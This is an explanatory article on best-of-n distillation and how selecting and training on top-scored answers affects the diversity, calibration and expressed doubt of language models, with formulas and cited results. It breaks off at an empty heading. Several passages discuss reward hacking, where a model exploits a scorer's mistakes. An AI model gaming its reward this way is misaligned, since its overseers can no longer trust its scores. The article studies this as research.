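# Best-of-n distillation and its effects on diversity, calibration and expressed uncertainty

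## What is best-of-n distillation, and what might it narrow?

Best-of-n distillation is a method for training a language model on the best of its own answers. The developer draws several answers to the same prompt, ranks them with an automatic scorer, and trains the model until a single new answer resembles the highest-ranked one. The method grew out of best-of-n sampling, which involves no training. Instead, the system draws n answers to every user request and returns the one with the highest score. This works well but takes n times as much computation. Kirk, Mediratta and colleagues (2023) drew 16 summaries of each Reddit post in *Understanding the Effects of RLHF on LLM Generalisation and Diversity*, and they remark that practitioners generally avoid best-of-n sampling because of the extra computation. Distillation does that computation once, during training. The name comes from *BOND*,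 by Sessa, Dadashi and colleagues (2024) at Google DeepMind, who wanted to get the quality of best-of-n sampling while generating only one answer.

Selection also discards answers. Some are wrong or badly written, but others are sound and use a different method, express doubt or reflect a different point of view. A model trained only on the selected answers is not trained to produce these. Researchers have therefore asked whether such training makes a model's answers less varied, its confidence less accurate, its expressions of doubt rarer, and its style and outlook more uniform.

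### One round, step by step

The candidate answers come from the reference model, usually one already trained on written examples to follow instructions (supervised fine-tuning). The scorer is either a reward model or a checker. A reward model is a language model that outputs a single number instead of text. People compare pairs of answers, and the model is trained to give the preferred answer a higher number; Kirk and colleagues had about 64,000 such comparisons of summaries. A checker runs code against tests or compares a final answer with a known one, so it doesn't rely on human preferences.

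Suppose the prompt is "Why do cats purr?" and n is 4. With scores invented for the illustration, one round goes like this:

1. The reference model writes four answers, with some randomness in the choice of each word so that they differ: "Because they are happy"; "Nobody is sure, as cats purr when content but also when injured"; "It may help their bones heal"; and a bulleted list that presents contentment, self-soothing and contact with kittens as settled fact.
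2. The reward model gives them 0.4, 1.1, 0.7 and 1.6.
3. The bulleted list wins, and the developer discards the rest.
4. After doing the same for every prompt in the collection, the developer trains the model on the winners as if people had written them, raising the probability of each successive word.
5. The new model goes to users, or takes the reference model's place for another round.

Selection depends only on how the answers rank, so the hedged answer would still have been discarded if it had scored 1.59, and the training data contains no record of it.

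In notation, with $\pi_{\rm ref}$ for the reference model, $x$ for the prompt and $r$ for the scorer, the winner is

$$y^* = \arg\max_{1\le i\le n} r(x,y_i), \qquad y_1,\dots,y_n \sim \pi_{\rm ref}(\cdot\mid x).$$

*Faster WIND* (2024) calls the distribution of these winners the best-of-n policy, "policy" being the reinforcement-learning word for a model seen as a distribution over answers. Distillation looks for a model whose single samples follow that distribution as closely as possible. The usual yardstick is KL divergence,

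$$\mathrm{KL}(p\,\|\,q)=\sum_y p(y)\log\frac{p(y)}{q(y)},$$

which is zero when the two distributions agree and, with natural logarithms, comes in units called nats. If $p$ always gives one answer and $q$ gives that answer a quarter of the time, the divergence is log 4, or about 1.39 nats.

The order of the two distributions matters. With the winners' distribution first (the forward direction), a model is penalised heavily for missing any kind of answer that the winners include. Sessa and colleagues show that plain imitation of winners, usually called rejection sampling fine-tuning, minimises this forward divergence. With the trained model first (the backward direction), the model is penalised for giving answers that rarely win, and it can avoid the penalty by keeping to a few safe ones. BOND combines the two directions, weighting them equally in its main experiments.

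### Which answers survive

In the textbook version of best-of-n distillation, a reward model picks one winner. Many current recipes keep more than one answer, and the rule for keeping them determines what the model learns besides correctness. *Zephyrus-R1* (2026), on agents that answer questions about weather, describes a top-k rule that keeps at most two fully correct runs per question, preferring fewer execution errors, then fewer turns, then shorter text. When correct runs tie on errors and turns, the rule favors the shorter one, so the model also learns a preference for short answers that is unrelated to the weather.

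Another option is to keep everything that passes a checker. *WHALE* (2026) does this repeatedly, drawing each new batch from a recent copy of the model. Leaving out its notation for the surrounding software, the method maximises

$$\frac{1}{T}\sum_{(x,\tau)\in S^+}\sum_{t}\log p_\theta(\tau_t\mid x,\tau_{<t}),$$

where $S^+$ is the set of accepted runs, $\tau_t$ is the word or word fragment (token) at position $t$ of a run, and $T$ is the number of tokens that the model wrote in all of them. Within one prompt, this rule treats all correct answers alike: a method that made up a third of the correct runs makes up about a third of the accepted ones. Across prompts it is lopsided. An easy question on which every run passes contributes the most text, and a question on which every run fails contributes none, so the training leans towards what the model could already do.

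*The Verification Horizon* (2026), a study of rewards for coding agents, uses a score threshold, which is an intermediate case. The model Qwen 3.6 Turbo was trained on software written by a stronger model, keeping only work that an evaluator scored at least 8. Its score on the paper's test rose from 11.41 to 23.52. Training on a random sample of about the same size, filtered only by simple rules, raised it to 21.61. Most of the gain therefore came from imitating the stronger model, and selecting by score added about two points. This also matters when measuring variety, because a model trained on another model's best outputs may inherit that model's narrowness.

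Direct comparisons of these selection rules are scarce and noisy. *Diagnosing Sampled LLM Reasoning in Formal Geometry* (2026) compared keeping all correct solutions, keeping only the one a verifier ranked best, and using a targeted mixture. Training on all correct solutions gave 60.10% on easy and medium problems in one run and 55.70% in a second run that differed only in its random seed. Because changing the seed alone can shift the score by 4.4 points, one run per rule isn't enough to establish which rule is better.

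Some methods also train on the discarded answers. Sessa and colleagues describe a method by Gui and colleagues (2024) that imitates the best of n answers and also uses the best and worst as a pair for direct preference optimisation (DPO). In the example above, the pair would be the bulleted list and "Because they are happy". Slinko, Zavidnyi and colleagues (2026), in *Step Rejection Fine-Tuning*, call rejection sampling fine-tuning a standard method for training agents. They improve on it by keeping failed runs but training only on the steps that a critic model judges sound. On a benchmark of real software bugs, this raised the share of solved tasks by 3.7%, compared with 2.4% from discarding the failed runs.

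### Related methods and published recipes

Much of the evidence on narrowing comes from models trained with other kinds of preference tuning, the general term for training that makes preferred answers more likely. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) with the algorithm PPO samples answers from the model as it changes, making those with better-than-expected reward more likely and the others less likely, usually with a penalty for KL divergence from the reference model. DPO uses a fixed set of answer pairs, without fresh samples or a separate reward model, and widens the gap in probability between the preferred and the rejected answer. Training a model to imitate best-of-n winners lowers the probability of losing answers only indirectly, because probabilities must sum to one.

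Researchers were using best-of-n distillation before it had that name. In STaR (2022), Zelikman and colleagues had a model write out its reasoning, retrained it on the reasoning that reached the known answer, and repeated the process. RAFT (Dong and colleagues, 2023) used a reward model to select the best outputs. ReST (Gulcehre and colleagues, 2023) alternated between generating a large batch of outputs and training on those that scored above a rising threshold. In *Iterative Preference Learning from Human Feedback* (2023), Xiong, Dong and colleagues describe both RAFT and ReST as repeated learning from the best-of-n policy and note that Meta's Llama 2 project used the approach.

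Google used BOND for its Gemma 1.1 models, and the *Gemma 3 Technical Report* (2025) lists improved versions of it in the reinforcement-learning phase. *GLM-5* (2026), a report on the large language model of the same name, describes using rejection sampling to produce training data for logic, coding and agent tasks, followed by several stages of reinforcement learning. Selection and reinforcement learning can also alternate. For *Hy-Embodied-VLM-1.0* (2026), a model for agents in the physical world, the developers ran reinforcement learning first, drew four candidates per query from the resulting model, kept about a million examples after filtering, trained a clean copy of the original model on them, and then ran reinforcement learning again. All three recipes combine selection with other training, so a loss of variety in the finished model is not enough to show that selection caused it.

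### Four properties that can come apart

Output diversity is how much a model's answers to the same prompt differ in wording, meaning or position. Mode collapse is an extreme loss of diversity, where a model that could have given many kinds of answer gives only one or a few. Calibration is how closely a model's confidence matches how often it is right. Expressed uncertainty is doubt that a reader can see, such as a "probably", a stated percentage or an "I don't know". The last property, style and viewpoint, covers how uniform a model's manner is across different prompts. It also covers pluralism, which is a model's ability to represent the range of reasonable human views or to adopt one of them on request.

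These are easy to run together, and a simple question shows why that is a mistake. Someone asks which city was Australia's seat of government in 1920. One model answers "Probably Melbourne, though I'm not certain" sixteen times out of sixteen. Its variety is nil and its doubt is in plain view. If its "probably" answers turn out right about as often as the word suggests, its calibration is good too. A second model splits its sixteen answers between Melbourne, Sydney and Canberra, stating each one flatly. It has plenty of variety, but a user who sees a single answer learns nothing of it. (The answer is Melbourne, so here losing variety would be an improvement.)

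### How researchers measure them

Kirk and colleagues separate two kinds of diversity. For each of 500 prompts they drew 16 answers and applied a diversity score $D$ to every set of 16. The average of those scores is per-prompt diversity:

$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} D(O_i),$$

with $O_i$ for the set of answers to prompt $i$ and $N$ for the number of prompts. Across-prompt diversity takes one answer from each prompt, pools them and scores the pool. It can catch a habit that per-prompt diversity misses, such as opening every answer, whatever the subject, with the same compliment.

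The score $D$ itself comes in several forms:

- Distinct n-grams count the different runs of one to five consecutive words in a set of answers. The usual version, EAD, divides by the number that random drawing would produce, because long texts repeat themselves more and a raw ratio would favour short ones.
- Embedding distance turns each answer into a vector that represents its meaning, commonly with a tool called Sentence-BERT, and subtracts the average similarity between vectors from 1.
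- NLI diversity uses a classifier for natural language inference to find pairs of answers that contradict each other (more diverse) or imply each other (less diverse).
- The Vendi score converts the similarities into an effective number of different answers. It is 1 when all the answers are identical. Sixteen answers that fall into two equal groups, identical inside each group and wholly unrelated between them, score 2.

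The choice of diversity measure can reverse a conclusion. *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* (Karouzos, Tan and Aletras, 2026) measured the diversity of stories by Olmo 3 Think, a model trained to imitate two other models and then trained with DPO and reinforcement learning, not best-of-n distillation. Compared with the untuned base model, EAD rose from 0.23 to 0.80, indicating a richer vocabulary, while embedding distance fell from 0.54 to 0.20, indicating that the stories were more alike. Absolute values are also hard to compare between studies because sampling temperature (the setting for randomness) varies. Karouzos and colleagues used 0.6 and Kirk and colleagues used 1, and a lower temperature generally makes answers more alike.

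On problems with a checkable answer, researchers often report pass@k, the chance that at least one of k sampled answers is correct. If each sample independently has probability $p$ of being right, this equals $1-(1-p)^k$, so a model that is right one time in ten gets at least one correct answer in 16 tries about 81% of the time. Pass@k is a poor measure of variety, though it is often used as one because a model that repeats a single answer gains nothing from extra tries. *Are We Measuring Strategy or Phrasing?* (2026) examines a small model before and after GRPO, a form of reinforcement learning that compares each answer's reward with the average of its group. Pass@32 on mathematics problems rose from 60.3% to 65.1%, yet a measure of how many different solution approaches appeared in 16 answers fell from 2.30 to 1.71. Pass@k rose despite the narrower range of approaches because single answers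 had become right far more often.

The standard measure of calibration is expected calibration error (ECE). To compute it, researchers group answers by similar confidence, find the gap between average confidence and accuracy in each group, and average the gaps, weighted by group size. Suppose a model gives 60 answers at 90% confidence, of which 45 are right, and 40 answers at 60% confidence, of which 24 are right. The gaps are 15 points and zero, so the ECE is 0.09. A low ECE does not guarantee that the confidence is useful. For example, a model that reports 70% confidence on every question and is right 70% of the time has an ECE of zero, but its confidence doesn't help distinguish right answers from wrong ones.

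The effect on confidence depends largely on how confidence is measured. It can be the probability the model assigns to its answer, a percentage written in the answer, or the share of repeated samples that agree. If it is measured by agreement, less varied answers directly raise confidence, whether or not the model has become more accurate.

*A Roadmap to Pluralistic Alignment* (Sorensen, Moore and colleagues, 2024) defines three forms of pluralism. A model has Overton pluralism if it presents every reasonable answer to a question, possibly within one response. It has steerable pluralism if it argues faithfully from whichever perspective the user requests. It has distributional pluralism if its samples match the spread of answers in a population. For example, about 60% of its samples would support compulsory voting if 60% of the population did. The paper calls such a model "well-calibrated"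 to the population, which is different from calibration in the sense of confidence matching accuracy. The three forms can conflict. A reward model that gives its highest scores to balanced essays could produce a model that always lays out both sides, which is good Overton pluralism, but never answers yes or no as a voter would.

Any such measurement also needs a reference group, the people whose judgements define success. *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models* (2026) keeps the three forms and adds a choice of reference group, which can be a whole population, a country or region, or a subgroup. A model that matches the national 60% could still badly misrepresent the country's young voters.

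## How far does one round of selection shift the outputs?

A short formula gives the exact probability of every answer after best-of-n selection. Best-of-n distillation trains a model to match this distribution. The trained model may not match it, but the formula shows the effect of selection before any training.

### The distribution of winners

The formula, which Sessa and colleagues derive, needs two quantities for each answer $y$. Let $p_\le(y)$ be the chance that a fresh answer from the reference model scores no higher than $y$, and $p_<(y)$ the chance that it scores strictly lower. If no two different answers tie, the probability that $y$ wins among $n$ draws is

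$$\pi_{\rm BoN}(y)=\pi_{\rm ref}(y)\times p_{\le}(y)^{\,n-1}\times\sum_{i=1}^{n}\left[\frac{p_<(y)}{p_\le(y)}\right]^{i-1}.$$

The term $\pi_{\rm ref}(y)$ is how often the reference model gives the answer $y$ in a single draw. The power $p_\le(y)^{n-1}$ penalizes low rank. It is the chance that none of the other $n-1$ draws beats $y$, which is 1 for the best possible answer. For an answer in the middle of the ranking, it is one in eight at n = 4 and one in 32,768 at n = 16. The sum accounts for an answer's n chances to be drawn, without counting extra wins when it is drawn more than once. The sum is 1 for the worst answer, which wins only if all n draws produce it, and close to n for a good answer so rare that it almost never appears twice.

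Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2025), in *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy*, give the same probability in a form that is easier to compute, $p_\le(y)^n - p_<(y)^n$. This is the chance that all n draws score no higher than $y$, minus the chance that they all score strictly lower. One of their toy models has only three answers, with probabilities of 30%, 60% and 10% from worst to best. Selection changes them as follows:

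| | Worst answer | Middle answer | Best answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single sample | 30% | 60% | 10% |
| Best of 4 | 0.8% | 64.8% | 34.4% |
| Best of 16 | under 0.001% | 18.5% | 81.5% |

The middle answer's share grows at n = 4, because it picks up some of the share that the worst answer loses, but falls to less than a third of its original level at n = 16. A moderately rated kind of answer can therefore look safe in a test with few candidates but mostly disappear when there are more.

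Real answers are usually long, so any particular text is very unlikely. The sum is then close to n, and selection multiplies the probability of each answer by about $n\,p_\le(y)^{n-1}$. At n = 4, answers in the top 37% of the ranking become more likely and all others less likely. At n = 16, only the top 17% become more likely. No answer can become more than n times as likely as before, but there is no comparable limit on how much less likely an answer can become. An answer in the middle of the ranking becomes half as likely at n = 4 and 1/2,048 as likely at n = 16.

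Wahi (2026) points out in *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* that selection also can't return an answer that the reference model never draws. An excellent answer with a probability of one in a thousand appears among 16 candidates only 1.6% of the time. Any variety in the selected answers was already in the reference model, though perhaps at very low probability.

### Distance from the reference model

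Researchers usually summarise the whole shift as the KL divergence of the winners' distribution from the reference model. For long answers the calculation is short. The logarithm of the multiplier is $\log n + (n-1)\log p_\le(y)$, and among winners the average of $\log p_\le(y)$ is $-1/n$. The divergence is therefore

$$\log n-\frac{n-1}{n},$$

or 0.64 nats at n = 4 and 1.84 nats at n = 16. It grows slowly: going from 16 candidates to 64 costs four times the computation and brings it to 3.17.

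Beirami and colleagues proved that this expression, which many papers had treated as the exact divergence, is only an upper bound, and that the true value can be much smaller when the reference model has few plausible answers. For example, if a model answers 0 or 1 with equal probability and 1 scores higher, best-of-16 almost always returns 1. The true divergence is then about log 2, or 0.69 nats, and can't exceed that for any n, while the formula gives 1.84 and keeps growing with n. With L equally likely answers, the divergence levels off once n is around L.

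The usual formula can overstate the divergence substantially when the same answer is likely to appear more than once among the candidates. If no answer has a probability above $\delta$, the overstatement is at most $2n(n-1)\delta$. This is negligible for an essay, but when Beirami and colleagues tried the prompt "What is the capital of France?" with Google's Gemma 9B model, the formula was already far too high at about 20 candidates. So on short factual questions, a single round shifts the outputs less than the formula suggests.

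The benefit of selection has an equally simple formula. The win rate is the chance that the selected answer beats a single fresh sample from the reference model, with the same scorer as judge. Picture n + 1 draws, of which n go to best-of-n sampling and one to its opponent. Each is equally likely to be the best, so the win rate is

$$\frac{n}{n+1},$$

or 80% at n = 4 and 94% at n = 16. Ties lower it, and in the model that answers 0 or 1 it never rises above 75%. A win rate of 94% also doesn't mean that people would prefer the selected answer 94% of the time, because the judge here is the scorer that did the selecting.

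### Only rank counts

Neither formula contains the scores themselves, because selection depends only on rank. Ordinary RLHF also uses the size of the scores: it maximises their average minus a KL penalty with weight $\beta$. The ideal solution is

$$\pi_{\rm RL}(y)\propto\pi_{\rm ref}(y)\exp\!\left(\frac{r(y)}{\beta}\right).$$

Best-of-n sampling has the same form, since $p_\le(y)^{n-1}$ equals $\exp\big((n-1)\log p_\le(y)\big)$. Sessa and colleagues show that it solves an RLHF problem in which the logarithm of the answer's rank, with a small correction for duplicates, replaces the score and the penalty weight is $1/(n-1)$. Choosing n therefore sets the strength of the optimisation, with a penalty weight of 1/3 at n = 4 and 1/15 at n = 16.

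A logarithm rises steeply at first and then flattens. Moving an answer from the 1st percentile to the 10th counts as much as moving it from the 10th to the very top, so this objective mainly rewards avoiding bad answers. Sessa and colleagues conjecture that the method is more resistant to reward hacking, the exploitation of a scorer's mistakes, both for this reason and because it ignores the size of scores.

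Ignoring size has a cost, however. Suppose a reward model always ranks answers of kind A, say bulleted lists, above answers of kind B, plain paragraphs. The reference model writes lists 40% of the time. A paragraph can win only if all n candidates are paragraphs, so the share of lists after selection is

$$1-0.6^n,$$

which is 87% at n = 4 and 99.97% at n = 16. These numbers are the same whether lists score 3 points higher or 0.01 points higher. RLHF on the raw scores, with the same penalty weight of 1/3 as best-of-4, would raise the share of lists to 99.98% for a gap of 3 points, but only from 40% to 40.7% for a gap of 0.01. A slight but perfectly consistent bias in the reward model, which RLHF would barely pass on, can therefore nearly eliminate a kind of answer under best-of-n sampling.

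The two methods agree exactly only in a special case. Balasundaram and Rameshwar (2026), in *The Asymptotics of Language Model Alignment with Memory*, prove that for an output of a single step, agreement requires the share of answers scoring below a given value to rise exponentially with that value, up to a fixed maximum score. The logarithm of rank is then a linear function of the score. They also show that the divergence per token between the two distributions goes to zero as outputs get longer, assuming that the score is a sum of local scores along the text and that n grows exponentially with length. At a budget of 0.1 nats per token, a 100-token answer would need about 22,000 candidates, so the result is weak evidence that the methods agree closely at n = 4 or 16.

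Real reward models are rarely as consistent as the one in the example of lists and paragraphs, so the winners are more varied than that example suggests. *Majority of the Bests* (Rakhsha, Madan and colleagues, 2025) measured best-of-n sampling, without training, on multiple-choice mathematics problems, with Qwen2.5-3B as the reference model and ArmoRM as the reward model. On one problem, the reference model was right 30% of the time. If correct solutions had always scored higher than wrong ones, success would have been almost certain with 64 candidates. But the scores of right and wrong solutions overlapped, and the success rate stayed below 80% even with many candidates. Across 500 problems, best-of-64 had a success rate between 10% and 90% on about 175.

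When the scores of two kinds of answer overlap, their averages don't determine which kind is selected more often. Yano, Ishibashi and Oyamada (2026), in *Tail Competition Explains Scaling in Best-of-N Sampling for Verifiable Problems*, treat selection as a competition between the highest scores of correct and incorrect answers, and the same reasoning applies to any two kinds. Suppose 90% of samples are cautious answers with scores spread evenly between 0.4 and 0.6, and 10% are bold answers with scores spread evenly between 0 and 1. Both kinds have the same average score, and each wins half of the head-to-head comparisons. But the share of bold answers rises from 10% to 17% at n = 4, 49% at n = 16 and 93% at n = 64, because only bold answers can score above 0.6. A reward model that favors neither kind on average can therefore still change the mix, and a test that compares answers in pairs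 would not detect this.

### What selection is optimal for

Gui, Gârbacea and Veitch (2024), in *BoNBoN Alignment for Large Language Models and the Sweetness of Best-of-n Sampling*, asked which distribution achieves the highest win rate at a given KL divergence from the reference model. The exact solution multiplies the probability of each answer by $\exp(c\,p_\le(y))$, with the constant $c$ set by the permitted divergence. At the same divergence, best-of-n sampling comes within one percentage point of the optimal win rate, and the gap is largest at n = 2 and shrinks as n grows.

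Sriraman and Block (2026), in *Revisiting the (Sub)Optimality of Best-of-N for Inference-Time Alignment*, extend the case to imperfect reward models. If the reward model seldom disagrees with the true preference when comparing two typical answers, best-of-n sampling with a well-chosen n is also optimal for the true win rate. Too many candidates still lead to reward hacking. The resistance that Sessa and colleagues hoped for is therefore limited, because ignoring the size of scores gives no protection when the reward model ranks the wrong answer first.

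Both results depend on win rate being the right goal. Win rate counts narrow and huge victories equally, and Gui and colleagues accept that it is unsuitable where the difference matters. *Soft Best-of-n Sampling for Model Alignment* (2025) has an example with three answers that have probabilities of 75%, 20% and 5% and scores of 0.016, 0.164 and 0.820. Best-of-4 returns the best answer only 19% of the time and the middle one 50% of the time. At the same KL divergence, the distribution with the highest average score would return the best answer about 34% of the time. Best-of-n sampling doesn't come close to the best trade-off between score and divergence here until n is about 50.

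### Distance is not the same as lost variety

It is tempting to read the KL divergence as a measure of how much variety selection has removed. A better measure for this purpose is entropy,

$$H=-\sum_y p(y)\log p(y),$$

which is zero when a model always gives the same answer and $\log k$ when it gives k answers equally often. Selection can raise it. Suppose that 90% of a model's samples are one stock refusal with a low score, and the other 10% are spread evenly over ten equally good answers, with ties broken at random. At n = 16, the refusal wins only if all 16 candidates are refusals, which happens 18.5% of the time. Each of the ten good answers goes from 1% to about 8%, and entropy rises from 0.56 to 2.36 nats.

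Here is the same calculation for lists and paragraphs, counting only which of the two kinds appears:

| Example at n = 16 | KL divergence from the reference model | Entropy before | Entropy after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lists always outrank paragraphs | 0.91 nats | 0.67 nats | 0.003 nats |
| One refusal, ten good answers | 1.42 nats | 0.56 nats | 2.36 nats |

The outputs moved further from the reference model in the example where they became more varied. Selection can narrow or widen the range of outputs, depending on what the reference model did too often. If its most common answer is a poor one, removing it gives other answers a larger share of the outputs.

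The entropy gain in the refusal example, however, depends on the ten good answers being tied. If the scorer ranks them in a strict order, even by tiny margins, the result changes little at n = 16, where entropy still rises to 2.28 nats. But at n = 256 the top answer wins 92% of the time, and entropy falls below its starting value to 0.29 nats, compared with 2.30 nats when ties are broken at random.

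Scorers differ in how often they produce ties. A checker that only passes or fails an answer produces them often, and choosing randomly among the passing answers preserves their relative proportions. A reward model gives scores with many decimal places and almost never produces a tie, so it ranks even answers that a person might consider equally good. Given enough candidates, a reward model will narrow the set of acceptable answers, which a pass/fail checker won't do, unless the scores within that set are mostly noise.

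KL divergence can also miss changes that readers would notice at once. Gui and colleagues trained a 2.8-billion-parameter model with several methods, including DPO and their own method of imitating best-of-n winners, and found large differences in answer length that the estimated divergence did not reflect. Some of the DPO models nearly doubled the average length. Wahi argues that a small shift can concentrate probability on one behaviour if that behaviour was already fairly common. The argument is theoretical, with no new language-model experiments, but the example of lists and paragraphs supports it.

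### A small measurement of vocabulary

Direct measurements of variety after selection alone, without training, are scarce. Verma, Phan and Trivedi (2025), in *Watermarking Degrades Alignment in Language Models*, provide a small one. They were studying watermarks, which leave a detectable statistical signal in a model's choice of words, and used best-of-n sampling to repair the resulting damage to safety and truthfulness. To check for a loss of variety, they pooled the answers to many prompts and calculated the type-token ratio, the number of different words divided by the total number of words:

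| | Llama-3.1-8B, Gumbel watermark | Llama-3.1-8B, KGW watermark | Phi-3-mini, Gumbel watermark | Phi-3-mini, KGW watermark |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single sample | 0.1000 | 0.1025 | 0.1201 | 0.1230 |
| Best of 2 | 0.1034 | 0.1056 | 0.1132 | 0.1184 |

The ratio rose by about 3% for Llama and fell by 4% to 6% for Phi, so vocabulary diversity across prompts changed little and in no consistent direction. These results are too narrow to support Verma and colleagues' conclusion that selection preserves the variety that users experience. The ratio measures only across-prompt diversity, so answers to the same prompt may still have become more alike, and it isn't corrected for text length, which selection can change. The watermarks may also have helped preserve variety, since the paper suggests that their randomness forces different word choices from one prompt to the next. Choosing between only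 two candidates also limits how far selection can shift the outputs. At n = 2 the KL divergence is at most 0.19 nats, and even a reward model that always ranked lists above paragraphs would raise the share of lists only from 40% to 64%.

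## Does training on the winners narrow more than choosing them?

Selection and training can each reduce the variety of a model's outputs. In the example of lists and paragraphs, choosing the best of four answers raises the share of lists from 40% to 87%. A model that learns the winners' distribution exactly will also write lists 87% of the time. If it writes them 99% of the time, training has removed most of the paragraphs that were left after selection. Whether training causes this further loss depends largely on the loss function and on how many winners per prompt are in the training data.

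### Two directions of error

Forward KL (winners' distribution first) and backward KL (trained model first) can rank the same two imperfect models in opposite orders. Suppose the winners are 49.5% confident answers, 49.5% hedged answers and 1% nonsense. Here are the divergences, in nats, for two badly fitted models:

| | Narrow model: 98% confident, 1% hedged, 1% nonsense | Broad model: one third of each |
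|---|---|---|
| Forward KL | 1.59 | 0.36 |
| Backward KL | 0.63 | 0.91 |
| Average of the two | 1.11 | 0.63 |

The broad model has the lower forward KL even though a third of its answers are nonsense, and the narrow model, which almost never hedges, still has the lower backward KL.

The two directions also call for different training procedures. Plain imitation of winners follows the gradient of forward KL:

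$$\nabla\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi_{\rm BoN}\,\|\,\pi)=-\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_{\rm BoN}}\big[\nabla\log\pi(y)\big].$$

Training to reduce backward KL samples answers from the model being trained and makes the high-ranking ones more likely. This is a policy gradient method, a basic technique of reinforcement learning. It can hurt variety, because once the model stops producing a kind of answer, the samples no longer include it, and training can't directly make it more likely again.

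BOND's mixture of the two is the Jeffreys divergence, with $w$ for the weight of the backward part:

$$(1-w)\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi_{\rm BoN}\,\|\,\pi)+w\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\rm BoN}).$$

Sessa and colleagues compared forward KL alone, backward KL alone and an equal mixture of the two on XSum, a task of summarizing news articles very briefly, with n = 8. The reference model was a fine-tuned T5, an older, smaller language model. They estimated each summary's rank by comparing it with 16 samples from the reference model. Only the equal mixture came close to the winners' distribution in both forward and backward KL. Its summaries ranked about as high as those from backward KL alone and higher than those from forward KL alone. Backward KL alone left a larger forward divergence, which suggests that the model lost some kinds of winning summary, but the experiment measured divergence and rank,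 not variety.

The Gemma models were trained with a version of the method that needs less compute and compares each new answer with only two others. Its backward part penalises an answer only if it scores below both. An answer at the 90th percentile scores below both only 1% of the time, so the backward part does almost nothing to favour the best answers over other good ones. The forward part still trains the model to imitate the better of the two comparison answers.

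### One winner per prompt

Imitation spreads a model over the winners' distribution only if training supplies enough winners. A simple dataset for rejection sampling fine-tuning has one winner $y_i^*$ for each of $M$ prompts, and the loss is

$$L=-\frac{1}{M}\sum_{i=1}^{M}\log\pi(y_i^*\mid x_i).$$

Each term is at least zero, and reaches zero only when the model gives the prompt's stored winner a probability of 1. The model with the lowest possible loss therefore has no variety on the training prompts, however varied the winners' distribution was. Forward KL still pushes the model to cover its whole target, but the target for each prompt is now a single text.

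Storing more winners per prompt changes where the loss is lowest. With three lists and one paragraph, it reaches its minimum when the model gives each of the four texts a probability of 25%. Drawing fresh winners at every step also avoids the problem, because the model doesn't keep training on the same text.

The argument is weaker for new prompts, which are most of what users send. Suppose a developer stores one best-of-4 winner for each of 1,000 prompts, giving about 870 lists and 130 paragraphs. If nothing in a prompt indicates which format will win, the best prediction for a new prompt is an 87% chance of a list. A model that writes lists 87% of the time has an average loss of 0.39 on the format of new winners, compared with 0.61 for a model that writes lists 99% of the time. Training on one winner per prompt can therefore teach the right proportions, because the winners vary across prompts.

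The model may memorise the stored winners and become equally certain on new prompts. Dang, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Weight Ensembling Improves Reasoning in Language Models*, cite a known result about linear classifiers. If a straight boundary separates the training examples perfectly, further training keeps pushing the predicted probabilities towards 0 and 1, even though every example is already classified correctly. They suspect that something similar happens when large models train on reasoning. If so, the number of passes over the data matters as much as the selection rule, and a rising loss on unseen winners would be a warning sign.

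### Does the shape of the target matter more?

GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues (2025), in *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse*, argue that the target distribution matters more to mode collapse than backward KL, which many researchers blame. A sufficiently flexible model can match its target by minimising KL in either direction, so if the target has only one likely answer, a perfectly trained model will produce only that answer.

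Their main case is reinforcement learning with a KL penalty of weight $\beta$. In its ideal solution, the relative probability of two answers is

$$\frac{\pi(y_1)}{\pi(y_2)}=\frac{\pi_{\rm ref}(y_1)}{\pi_{\rm ref}(y_2)}\exp\!\left(\frac{r(y_1)-r(y_2)}{\beta}\right).$$

If the reference model gives two answers equally often and $\beta=0.001$, which they describe as a common setting, a reward difference of 0.1 makes the better answer about $10^{43}$ times as likely as the other after training. When two answers have equal rewards, the exponential is 1, so the ratio of their probabilities stays the same for every $\beta$. A correct but unusual method that gets the same reward as the standard method therefore stays as rare relative to it as it was before training.

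The same comparison for best-of-n selection gives a much milder result. For long answers, the ratio is

$$\frac{\pi_{\rm BoN}(y_1)}{\pi_{\rm BoN}(y_2)}=\frac{\pi_{\rm ref}(y_1)}{\pi_{\rm ref}(y_2)}\left(\frac{p_\le(y_1)}{p_\le(y_2)}\right)^{n-1}.$$

If two equally common answers rank at the 99th and 95th percentiles, the better one becomes 1.13 times as likely as the other at n = 4 and 1.86 times as likely at n = 16. The target distribution of a single round therefore leaves plenty of variety among good answers, except where one kind of answer consistently outranks another. If a model collapses onto one answer after such a round, the training is more likely to be the cause than the target.

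GX-Chen and colleagues tested their argument with reinforcement learning, not training on selected samples. They rewarded Qwen2.5-3B equally for writing "1" or "2" in the correct format. Across a range of penalty weights and random seeds, the model ended up giving only one answer in all but one of the ordinary runs. Most runs settled on "1", which the starting model already favoured. The shape of the target can explain why those runs settled on "1", but not why others settled on "2".

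Chance during training could plausibly explain those. Dang and colleagues prove, in a simplified setting with several equally good options, that reinforcement learning without a KL penalty eventually settles on one of them. An option that happens to be reinforced early appears more often, so it is reinforced even more. With a penalty, the good options keep their original proportions. *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) likewise attributes this narrowing pressure to the goal of maximising average reward, and a KL penalty only counteracts it.

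The effect was much smaller when GX-Chen and colleagues trained Qwen3-1.7B on open-ended chat with a reward model. After GRPO, embedding distance fell from 0.220 to 0.193, but the average number of functionally distinct answers hardly changed, from 4.01 to 3.96, and vocabulary became more varied.

Some papers still blame the direction of the KL divergence. *Beyond Mode Collapse* attributes the narrowing under GRPO to backward KL, which reinforces the first successful solution found, and approximates forward KL instead. *The Choice of Divergence* (2026) also treats the standard backward KL penalty as a neglected cause of falling pass@k. *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* (2026) offers a way to reconcile this view with the one that blames the target. In its analysis, the ideal target keeps every valid output in its original proportion. If the model can't represent that target, however,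 a weak penalty pushes it towards distributions that it can represent but that may contain only a few valid outputs. The target therefore determines the result of perfect training, but the direction influences which outputs are lost when the model can't match the target.

GX-Chen and colleagues didn't test this on models trained to imitate winning answers. Their experiments used forward KL as a penalty for moving away from the reference model, and they show mathematically that this differs from minimising forward KL towards a fixed target. They do interpret STaR and RAFT, which train on filtered answers, as approximately minimising forward KL towards such a target.

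### Imitation of fixed solutions

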